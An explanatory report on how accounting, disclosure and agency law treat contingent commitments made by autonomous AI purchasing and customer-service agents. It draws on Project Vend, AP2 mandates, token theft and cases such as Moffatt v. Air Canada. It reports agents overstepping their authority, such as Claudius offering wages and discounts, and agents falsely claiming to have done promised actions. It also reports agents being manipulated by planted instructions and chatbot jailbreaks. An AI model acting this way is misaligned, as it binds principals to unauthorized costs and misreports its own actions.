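# Disclosure Rules for Contingent Commitments Made by Autonomous AI Agents

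## What is a contingent commitment, and how can an AI agent make one?

A contingent commitment is anything an AI agent has agreed to, holds or has instructions to do that can oblige its principal to pay or perform if a later event, the trigger, occurs. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions, such as placing orders or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Most of these commitments do not appear in the principal's accounts before the trigger, even when the sums are large. Disclosure rules would determine what a principal must record, report or limit in advance. Companies and banks already follow such rules for guarantees, lawsuits and trading positions, so much of the subject is about how far those rules apply when software makes the commitment.

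*Project Vend* (2025) includes a small example. In this experiment, the AI developer Anthropic let agents built on its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office. An engineer asked the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, whether it would sign a contract for onions in January at a price fixed now. Claudius and its manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead. The terms covered 400 lb at $0.65 a pound. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Seymour Cash called off the deal after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

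At $0.80 a pound, the top of the supplier range the agents had found, the shop would have owed only $60, but the terms did not cap the loss. The shop's main safeguard also would not have caught the contract. Anthropic had kept Claudius away from any payment interface so that a person would check each purchase, and this contract required no payment until January.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation from earlier computer science work that represents a commitment as six items, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In the onion contract, x is the shop, y is the engineer, φ is a January price above $0.65, α is paying the difference on 400 lb, and δ is January. The contract did not specify ρ. An accountant would want a seventh item, the maximum cost of α.

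An AI agent can make a contingent commitment just by writing a sentence. Claudius began negotiating an hourly wage with a staff member who was to guard the shop, though it had no authority to employ anyone. An agent can also promise something it has no means of doing. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for something later, such as a reminder or a callback. Four small open-weight models, running with no tools and no information about their own set-up, promised something the software could not do, or reported it as already done, in 45.9% of responses. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%. Every model also sometimes promised something it could have done but didn't call the tool needed to do it, so the promise existed only in the chat transcript. These rates are a poor guide to everyday frequency, since the researchers chose requests that invite such promises and found almost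 none in public chat logs. The results do show that a company cannot count its agents' promises by looking at what its systems have scheduled.

### Three kinds of commitment

An agent can hold three kinds of things: conditional obligations, credentials and standing orders. All three can cost the principal money, but only a conditional obligation can be a liability in the accounting sense. This is because the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), which applies in most large economies outside the United States, defines a liability as a present obligation that arises from past events and that the company expects to settle by giving up resources. An obligation is always owed to another party, even if nobody yet knows who that party is.

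A conditional obligation is a duty owed to another party that falls due only if a stated event happens. Air Canada's website chatbot created a well-known one. According to CBS News' *Air Canada chatbot costs airline discount it wrongly offered customer*, the chatbot led a passenger flying to his grandmother's funeral to believe that he could pay full fare and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts that he filed his claim within the 90 days the chatbot had given him, and the airline refused it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him a few hundred dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The case matters for the accounts because someone outside the company had a claim on it that depended only on his filing a form.

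A credential is a token, key, password or signed permission that lets its holder spend, sign or gain access in the principal's name. A company doesn't owe money merely because its agent holds a payment token, just as it doesn't when an employee carries a company card. It incurs a cost when the agent uses the token, and the agent can make a bad purchase without exceeding any limit. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorized every payment and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, so the user bears the loss unless some rule shifts it to someone else.

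A standing order is an instruction that stays in force and tells an agent to act whenever a condition is met, such as buying stock if the price falls below a limit. The principal gives it to its own agent and can withdraw it any time before it is triggered. Under IAS 37, spending that a company can still avoid through its own future actions is not a present obligation. According to IAS Plus's practitioner summary, *IAS 37*, planned expenditure stays off the balance sheet even when the board has authorized it.

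A standing order to buy if a supplier's price falls is not a contingent liability in the accounting sense, because the company controls the order, even though it doesn't control the price. That may change if the agent tells the supplier about the order. A board decision can become an obligation once the company has communicated it specifically enough for the people affected to rely on it. An agent that tells a supplier "we will take 500 cases if you go below $40" may therefore have turned a standing order into a conditional obligation.

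A bank's standing order pays a fixed sum on a fixed date, but the agents Ferreira (2026) describes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* weigh what they observe against standing commitments and decide for themselves whether to act, ask or wait. This makes their spending harder to predict from the instruction alone. Ferreira also separates the power to revoke an agent's authority from the power to switch the agent off. Different parties may hold these powers, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. Using either power stops future purchases but doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed.

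One kind of contingent commitment can also turn into another. When a price crosses the limit in a standing order, the agent uses a credential to sign a purchase order. The purchase order is a conditional obligation, which becomes an ordinary debt once the goods arrive. Conventional bookkeeping records the transaction only at that point.

### The accounting terms

Recognition means recording an amount on the balance sheet itself. A company recognizes an uncertain liability, which accountants call a provision, if it has a present obligation, will probably have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably.

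Disclosure means reporting a matter outside the balance sheet, whether in the notes to the accounts, in a filing, or directly to a counterparty or supervisor. A contingent liability is either a possible obligation or a present one that is unlikely to require payment or cannot be measured reliably. A company cannot recognize a contingent liability on its balance sheet, and instead describes it in the notes unless the chance of payment is remote. "Contingent commitment" is a much broader term that also covers credentials and standing orders, which normally do not appear even in the notes.

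An off-balance-sheet exposure is a possible loss or payment that is not recorded as a liability. Most such exposures are lawful and routine, although the term has had a bad reputation since Enron and the bank vehicles of 2007.

A common example is the executory contract, which neither side has yet performed or both have performed to an equal extent. A purchase order is an executory contract until someone delivers or pays. IAS 37 covers executory contracts only if they are onerous, meaning their unavoidable costs exceed the benefits the company expects. The right to the goods and the duty to pay for them roughly cancel out, and a 2014 IFRS Foundation staff paper notes that many such contracts would be measured at zero. They are still worth reporting because readers of accounts want to know about future cash flows, as the eCampusOntario textbook chapter *12.6 Commitments and Guarantees* argues.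 Companies must disclose contracts to buy property, plant and equipment for that reason, but this requirement does not cover goods for resale.

### A wholesaler with fifty agents

A fictional wholesaler runs 50 purchasing agents, each with a standing order to buy up to $50,000 of stock if a supplier's price crosses a limit. The board has set a tolerance of $250,000. The agents have also signed purchase orders that suppliers have not yet filled and promised customers they would match competitors' prices, and they hold several tokens. The core figures come from an invented example in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026), and the other details are also invented.

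| What the agents hold | Kind | Most it can cost | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 orders to buy stock | Standing order | $2.5 million | A supplier's price crosses the limit |
| Undelivered purchase orders | Conditional obligation (executory contracts) | $1.8 million | The supplier delivers |
| 400 price-match promises, at most $100 each | Conditional obligation | $40,000 | A customer finds a lower price |
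| One payment token | Credential | $200,000 a month | Anyone holding the token spends |
| 30 access tokens with no expiry date | Credential | No stated limit | Anyone holding a token uses it |

The four stated amounts, with one month of the token's limit, come to $4.54 million. This counts some money twice, because an agent may pay for a triggered purchase with the payment token. It also measures payments rather than losses, since the wholesaler gets stock for most of the money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assume in their simulation that a buyer recovers three quarters of a purchase's value on average. At that rate, $2.5 million of sudden buying would leave a loss of $625,000, still two and a half times what the board tolerates.

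Very little of this would show in the accounts. Unless some of the purchase orders have become onerous, the price-match promises are the only item in the table that could be a recorded liability today, and they are the smallest. Each promise alone will probably cost nothing, but IAS 37 requires the company to assess similar obligations as a class, and a few of the 400 customers will very likely find a lower price.

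### What is new, and what is not

Human buyers also sign orders and carry cards, but one difference is that agents can be far more numerous, because another buyer costs a salary and another agent costs little. A limit on each agent does not limit the total. In the simulation, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept the company's tolerance fixed and changed only the number of agents, with every purchase inside its individual cap. Ten agents stayed within the tolerance, fifty exceeded it 2.4 times over on average, and a thousand exceeded it 48 times over. The multiples depend on the chosen parameters, including a shared price alert that makes each agent a hundred times more likely to buy, but the rise in total spending as agents are added follows almost from arithmetic alone.

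The assumption that most needs support is the shared alert, and it has some. Fifty human buyers sent the same alert will react differently, if only because some are away when it arrives, but copies of one model are more alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analyzed 38,452 recorded runs from two public test suites for agents and found that the task, not the individual agent, determined which outside action followed, such as a payment or a deletion. On average, a single malicious instruction planted in a shared resource led to the same action in 84% of the runs that encountered it. Part of this similarity is competence, since good agents facing the same refund request ought to do the same thing, but it still means that their mistakes happen together.

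Similarity between agents also weakens supervision. Seymour Cash, the manager agent, had to approve Claudius's financial decisions, but it granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed the manager's blind spots to both agents running on the same underlying model.

The speed at which agents make commitments matters because the remedies are slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that the parties can contest or unwind an agreement that somebody has exploited, but adds that this works only at human speed. Before anyone can cancel, the agents may have resold the goods or made further promises that depend on them.

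Timing can also hide a commitment, because a balance sheet shows only the liabilities that exist at the end of the reporting period. Suppose the supplier's price crosses the limit on 10 February, all 50 agents buy, and the wholesaler has paid for and resold everything by 20 March. The accounts for 31 March will include the profit or loss on those sales, but they won't show that the company had committed ten times the board's tolerance. Traders have long opened and closed positions within a day. Agents let purchasing and customer service departments do the same, but these departments rarely have a trading desk's controls.

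Companies have long used quotas, approval limits and desk-level risk controls because individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody would have permitted. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, rejecting the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Many agents on the market also have less freedom than the wholesaler's. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants, but the user must approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, with users giving approval when they instruct the agent instead of at each purchase. A purchase that the user now sees before paying would then begin as a standing order.

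## What commitments do AI agents hold today?

The best-known consumer agents, OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, still ask the user before they pay for anything. But they can log in to accounts and keep working on an instruction after the user has closed the app. Agents that deal with customers have had looser controls, and some have given discounts and refunds that nobody at the company approved.

### Purchases the user approves

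OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026, describing them in *Introducing dots* as always-on agents. They can take on ongoing responsibilities, such as watching rental websites for an apartment that fits the user's budget, an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI turns dots on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, starting on 13 January according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). A company could therefore have agents acting on standing instructions before anyone has written rules for them.

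A dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the payment with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details, and each approval creates a record of what the user allowed.

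This order of events keeps contingent commitments small. A dot has no Wallet token to spend while it looks for a tent, and the user sees the tent and its price before any money moves. Wallet is also still limited in availability. OpenAI first offered it to US subscribers on the Pro plan, then extended it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

When Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, reached the UK in November 2026, Meta said that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) distinguishes between connecting a retailer, letting the agent read an inbox, and authorizing a purchase, and permission for the first two doesn't include the third. Earlier reports had suggested that Meta was giving the agent more freedom. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*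 (Constantin, 2026) introduced Muse in September as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for the user. In October, *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) reported that it would soon complete purchases independently at online stores that use Shopify.

A prepaid balance is another way to limit what an agent can spend. PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, lets users load money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2026). Their Claude or ChatGPT agent can then spend it at any merchant set up to deal with agents. The most the user can lose is the balance plus anything they add later.

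Like Wagman, OpenAI doesn't expect users to keep approving every purchase. It expects them eventually to hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes Forestell, a Visa executive, who suggests that after a user has approved a thousand purchases, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

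Constantin reports that United Airlines will block AI agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases. These restrictions and declined payments reduce what agents can spend, but if an agent has already promised a supplier that it will buy, the promise still stands when the payment is declined.

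### A signed mandate, step by step

If the user is absent during a purchase, the shop and the bank need some other proof of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this proof through signed mandates, each of which records what a principal has authorized an agent to do and the limits and expiry of that authorization. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives two typical instructions, both of them standing orders: buy these shoes when the price drops below $100, and buy two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, where work on it continues.

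AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, specifies two mandates for each purchase. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the card. An open mandate of either kind sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed one approves one particular basket. Older descriptions, such as PayPal's, use "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for roughly the same distinction.

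The documentation's worked example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. Following the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this when the user is absent:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the sneakers, a quantity of one and the shop. The payment mandate names the same shop and allows any price up to $200.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the drafts to the user. The user confirms their identity and consents, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and they expire after an hour.
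3. The user leaves. The agent puts the sneakers in a basket, and the shop signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which is the company that supplies the means of payment, compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one. If they match, it issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions and starts the payment. Its payment processor makes its own check, and the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

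When the user is present, there are no open mandates. The user sees the finished basket, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates after the user approves. If a shop can't tell whether a basket meets an absent user's conditions, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product, it can return an error that brings the user back to decide.

AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the user's consent and sign the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The key in the sneaker example is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". A shop that accepts a mandate signed this way is trusting the provider's account of what the user agreed to.

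The two mandates also limit what each party can see. The shop sees the sneakers and the conditions on them. It doesn't receive the payment mandate, which contains the $200 ceiling. This protects the buyer, because a shop that knew the ceiling could charge it. The card companies see the ceiling, the shop's name, the $199 and a hash of the order (a code that identifies the basket without revealing its contents). This separation depends on different companies filling the roles. AP2 lets one company fill several, so a shop that processes its own payments could see both mandates.

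The shop learns of the open checkout mandate only when the agent reaches checkout, so until then the mandate is just a standing order.

The maximum cost of an open mandate depends on which limits the user sets. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits on the price, the payee, the card, the date, the frequency of repeat payments and the total budget. The sample limits on price and frequency would together allow 12 monthly payments of up to $100.50 each, or $1,206 in total, and the sample budget would lower that to $1,000. But the expiry date and the number of repeats are optional, and a monthly mandate with no expiry date, number of repeats, budget or final date has no maximum cost. The specification recommends, but does not require, the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

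AP2 is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker example follows this by writing $200 as 20000. But the sample value for the price limit itself is 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who copied the wrong example could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low. Such errors are common in early versions of a standard and easy to fix, but anyone adding up mandates to measure exposure would have to check for them.

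Wagman objects more broadly that limits on price, timing and product leave out much of what a user wants, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". But AP2 lets developers define new types of condition, as long as they specify how to check them. A condition about refunds looks feasible, since the sample checkout already includes a returns policy. The condition "a hotel we would like" would be much harder for ordinary code to check.

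### Promises made in conversation

AP2 covers purchases, so an agent that offers a customer a discount in a chat window produces no mandate. The best evidence of how often agents can make such offers comes from Anthropic's shop.

In the first phase of Project Vend, in the spring of 2025, employees used the office messaging system to talk Claudius into issuing many discount codes. Other customers then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees, to whom it offered a 25% discount, made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

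A discount code creates a conditional obligation, because the shop has to charge less if the holder buys something. The cost to the shop is hard to predict because it depends on how many people hear about the code.

Anthropic's second phase gave Claudius its manager, Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic noted that both refunds and store credits meant giving up all the revenue. Someone monitoring only discounts would have concluded that the manager had solved the problem. Store credit is the clearest contingent commitment among these, because the shop owes goods at a time the customer chooses.

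The customers in this experiment were AI company staff who enjoyed testing the agent, so its generosity is weak evidence of the losses an ordinary shop should expect. But members of the public test chatbots too. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, got its chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe SUV for $1 and to call this a legally binding offer. The dealer didn't honor it. Air Canada, by contrast, had to compensate a customer who had relied in good faith on what its chatbot told them.

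Buyers' agents can also make existing promises more expensive for sellers. In another example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Stores can afford generous price-match policies partly because most customers never look at the price again. The fictional wholesaler with 400 price-match promises expected only a few claims. If every customer had an agent checking prices, the cost could move much closer to the full $40,000, even though the wholesaler's own agents had made no new promises.

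### Access tokens

An agent that works across several services needs access to each one. Many websites use OAuth, a standard protocol that lets a user give an application access without sharing a password. The application sends the user to the service's login page, which lists the permissions the application is requesting. If the user agrees, the service gives the application an access token, which it presents whenever it needs to read or change something.

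Access tokens are often short-lived, and Google's typically last an hour. But the service usually also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use. Salesforce, which companies use to store customer records, keeps one valid by default until somebody revokes it. A user who consents once can therefore give an application access for years.

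The permission can also outlast the user's purpose. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent may hold a valid token, approved weeks earlier, that permits checkout. If it places the order anyway, the retailer sees a valid token and completes the sale, because the instruction not to buy exists only in the agent provider's system.

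Unused tokens accumulate because removing them takes work. Uninstalling an application doesn't necessarily revoke its tokens, and an administrator who finds an old one often can't tell whether revoking it would break a process that still depends on it. The security company GitGuardian examined keys and passwords that developers had accidentally published on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2022 and found that 70% still worked in 2025. Owners probably pay even less attention to credentials that are idle but haven't been exposed.

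Dots can now also sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password, Ortiz reports. A password normally gives access to the whole account, including any card saved there and any subscription the account can change, whereas a token can be restricted to certain actions, such as reading a calendar.

The August 2025 theft of tokens from Drift shows how large this kind of exposure can become. Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by the company Salesloft, that talks to visitors on business websites. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts so that it could save details of these conversations there. According to Google's Threat Intelligence Group, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those accounts between 8 and 18 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens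 on 20 August, after the exports had ended.

The attackers searched the exported records for further credentials, such as passwords and keys for cloud services. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. It found no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all. The affected companies were exposed because an administrator had earlier connected the Drift chat agent to Salesforce and the permission was still in force. The Drift tokens didn't authorize spending and had no spending limit, so a register that recorded only sums of money would have valued them at zero.

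### Open-ended permission to spend

Blockchains are a rare case where researchers can count the permissions people have granted, because the ledger is public. On Ethereum, a user who wants an application to trade their tokens (here, units of a digital currency) first signs an approval that sets how many the application may take from their wallet. The approval stays in force until the application uses it up or the user changes it. Many applications request the largest number the system can store, which in practice gives them unlimited access to the user's holdings of that currency, including any added later.

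Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, examined approvals on Ethereum up to July 2021. Of 25.4 million approvals, 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. The researchers judged that 22% of users were at high risk of having their approved tokens stolen. All 22 of the applications they tested asked for unlimited approval. Only 0.2% of users followed what they considered good practice, approving the amount needed and spending it promptly.

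Convenience is the main reason for this. Every approval requires a transaction fee and an extra click, so one unlimited approval saves money and effort compared with many small ones. But it also exposes users to theft. In December 2021, attackers inserted code into the website of BadgerDAO, an investment application, that asked visitors for approvals. The attackers waited before using those approvals, then took about $120 million from users.

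The figures describe human users and are more than five years old, so they don't measure what agents hold today. They are still relevant because a user who is tired of approving purchases, or a developer who doesn't want a task to fail halfway, will likewise tend to grant an agent more than the task needs. AP2 makes expiry and budget optional, so users and developers decide whether to set those limits.

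### How many commitments are outstanding?

The total number of outstanding agent mandates is unknown, and AP2's design makes it hard to count them. The shop and the card companies see a mandate only when an agent presents it. An instruction to buy shoes below $100 may wait for weeks and then expire, leaving a record only with the user and the agent's provider. Counting completed purchases would therefore miss mandates that have not yet been triggered, which are the ones that matter most here. The specification does not require any of its five roles to keep a list of open mandates. It also leaves out of scope how long anyone must keep the records and what happens when one agent passes a mandate to another, and a count would depend on both.

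Existing figures measure other things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, but only some US subscribers can use Wallet, and each of them may have many standing instructions or none. CyberArk, which sells identity security software, reported in a 2025 survey that organizations had 82 machine identities for every human one. Most of those belong to ordinary programs and devices, so the ratio gives a sense of how many credentials companies manage rather than how many agents they have.

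Individual users can see some of the commitments their agents hold. The new version of the ChatGPT app has an activity view that shows what a user's dots are doing in the background and lets the user stop or redirect a task. To see its own commitments, a company would need the same information from every vendor whose agents it uses, as well as a record of the tokens its employees have granted and the promises in its chat transcripts.

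A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time, Fortune reports. These records would make completed purchases easier to trace, but they might omit a standing order that has not been triggered, since the agent has not yet acted on it.

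## When does an agent's promise bind the person or company behind it?

How a company should report an agent's promise depends on whether the promise legally binds the company. If it doesn't, it creates no legal liability for the company, which can usually leave it out of its accounts unless it has led people to expect that it will honor such promises anyway. If a court could rule either way, that uncertainty is itself a contingency, much like a pending lawsuit. For each of its 400 price-match promises, the fictional wholesaler is therefore uncertain both whether the customer will find a lower price and whether it would have to pay if so.

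Courts and tribunals have generally held companies to what their automated systems did. In 1972, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated. The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions, or when it follows them and still buys something its principal didn't want.

### Authority to bind a principal

Whether a human agent's promise binds the principal depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require, which is called implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The postal service costs $75 and UPS costs $95. If the mail has been unreliable, the agent can reasonably choose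 UPS, even though the principal never mentioned it. An agent who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50.

Apparent authority protects third parties. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Suppose the wholesaler tells a sales clerk never to promise more than $100 to match a price, and the clerk promises a customer $300. The customer doesn't know about the limit and has dealt with this clerk at the wholesaler's counter for years. The wholesaler probably owes the customer the $300, but it can try to recover the $200 above the limit from the clerk.

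If the clerk is software, the wholesaler can't recover the $200 from it. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, as the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* notes, so they can't own money or be sued. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) notes that under US law, liability is often shared or shifted when the agent is human, but an AI agent can't take any of it. The loss stays with the principal unless a contract or a court moves it to another company, such as the vendor.

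People who deal with an AI agent also lose some protection. A human agent who doesn't reveal that they are acting for someone else normally becomes a party to the contract, so the other side can sue them. An AI agent can't become a party. Riedl and Desai argue that developers should therefore build agents that disclose whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with that person or company.

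It is also unclear whether an AI agent's authority matters at all. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty tool. On this view, a program has no authority to exceed, because whatever it sends is the user's own message.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose one of the wholesaler's purchasing agents has a $50,000 limit but orders $80,000 of stock from a supplier that has never dealt with the wholesaler. Under agency law, the supplier would have to show that the wholesaler did something to make the larger order look authorized. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the order is the wholesaler's own, and the wholesaler would need another ground for avoiding it, such as mistake. A readable, signed mandate would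 help the wholesaler under either approach, since a supplier that has checked a $50,000 limit can't reasonably rely on an $80,000 order. Venable reported in April 2026 that US courts had not squarely addressed how agency doctrines apply to AI agents.

### The statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, addresses part of this problem. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without an individual reviewing each step. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that the website will then complete the sale.

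Under Section 14, therefore, a contract can exist even if no human at the company saw the order. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, and not every promise is enforceable. In common-law countries, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other party gives something in return. If a shop's agent offers a goodwill refund after the sale and the customer gives nothing for it, there may be no contract, although a customer who spends money in reliance on the promise may still have a claim.

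UETA's official comments assume that a program acts only within its preset programming. They add that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents that act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them. Judges can therefore apply the 1999 statute to a 2026 agent, but the statute gives them little guidance on how to treat an agent that ignores its instructions.

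The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In disputes over an agent's unintended purchase, the parties often disagree about attribution itself, which the Act leaves to other law.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024, lets the parties agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes those actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. Under this rule, the wholesaler's agents would bind the wholesaler, and a vendor that only supplied the software would not become a party to the orders.

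The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on a system's action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. The Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1 would have a good argument that both conditions were met. A supplier who receives an unusually large order at a normal price has little reason to suspect an error, so the second condition would probably not be met and the buyer would have to take the goods.

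This seems a sensible way to divide the risk, because it protects people who relied on an agent in good faith but not those who set out to trick it. Its weakness is the word "expected", since a company that has read about agents giving away stock may struggle to argue that it could not have expected its own agent to do the same. The Model Law also has no force anywhere until a country enacts it.

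### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a narrower decision than many summaries suggest. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found negligent misrepresentation, not a contract made by the chatbot. Negligent misrepresentation means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their detriment.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to another page on the airline's site, which ruled out claiming the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. The tribunal asked why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or shown that it took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

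The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but lawyers widely cite this one for rejecting the airline's defense that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

California has since barred a similar defense. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability for harm by arguing that the system caused it autonomously. The defendant can still contest liability by disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or arguing that someone else was at fault. Because AB 316 is about harm, it does little to settle whether a contract exists.

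How much a company owes can depend heavily on whether the customer's claim is for breach of contract or misrepresentation. A contract normally entitles the customer to what the agent promised, while misrepresentation compensates them for what they lost by believing it. The two amounts were close in Moffatt's case. But an enforceable contract for the $1 Tahoe would have required the dealer to sell a car worth tens of thousands of dollars for $1, even though the visitor had lost nothing by relying on the offer.

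### Trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on programs that contract with each other is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set its own prices. In April 2017, after an oversight at Quoine, the exchange's software lost access to outside market prices and stopped placing the orders that normally filled its order book.

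With the order book nearly empty, software at the exchange, Quoine, calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It began closing their positions by using their bitcoin to buy ether, another digital currency, at the best price available. B2C2's trading program also had no market orders on which to base a price, so it used a fallback price set by its programmer of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

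Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, since nobody would knowingly pay 250 times the market price. Under Singapore common law, that argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about a term. The law does not treat a program as having knowledge, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 in a thin market, without intending to exploit someone else's error. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had breached its contract with B2C2 by reversing them.

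One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He reasoned that any trader who had seen these prices would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not be legally better off because its trader was a program. The Model Law's rule is closer to his view, because it covers what the other party should have known as well as what it did know. In a country that had enacted it, a court might have let the surprised buyers out of the trades.

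The majority's approach depends on the type of software. Both programs were deterministic, meaning they did what their code specified, and one person had chosen the fallback price. A language-model agent that agrees to an absurd price may have no line of code that set it. The developer trained the model, the business wrote its instructions, and the user gave it a task, but it may be that none of them thought about the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* said that the law on knowledge would have to develop as disputes arose over AI systems that could be said to have minds of their own.

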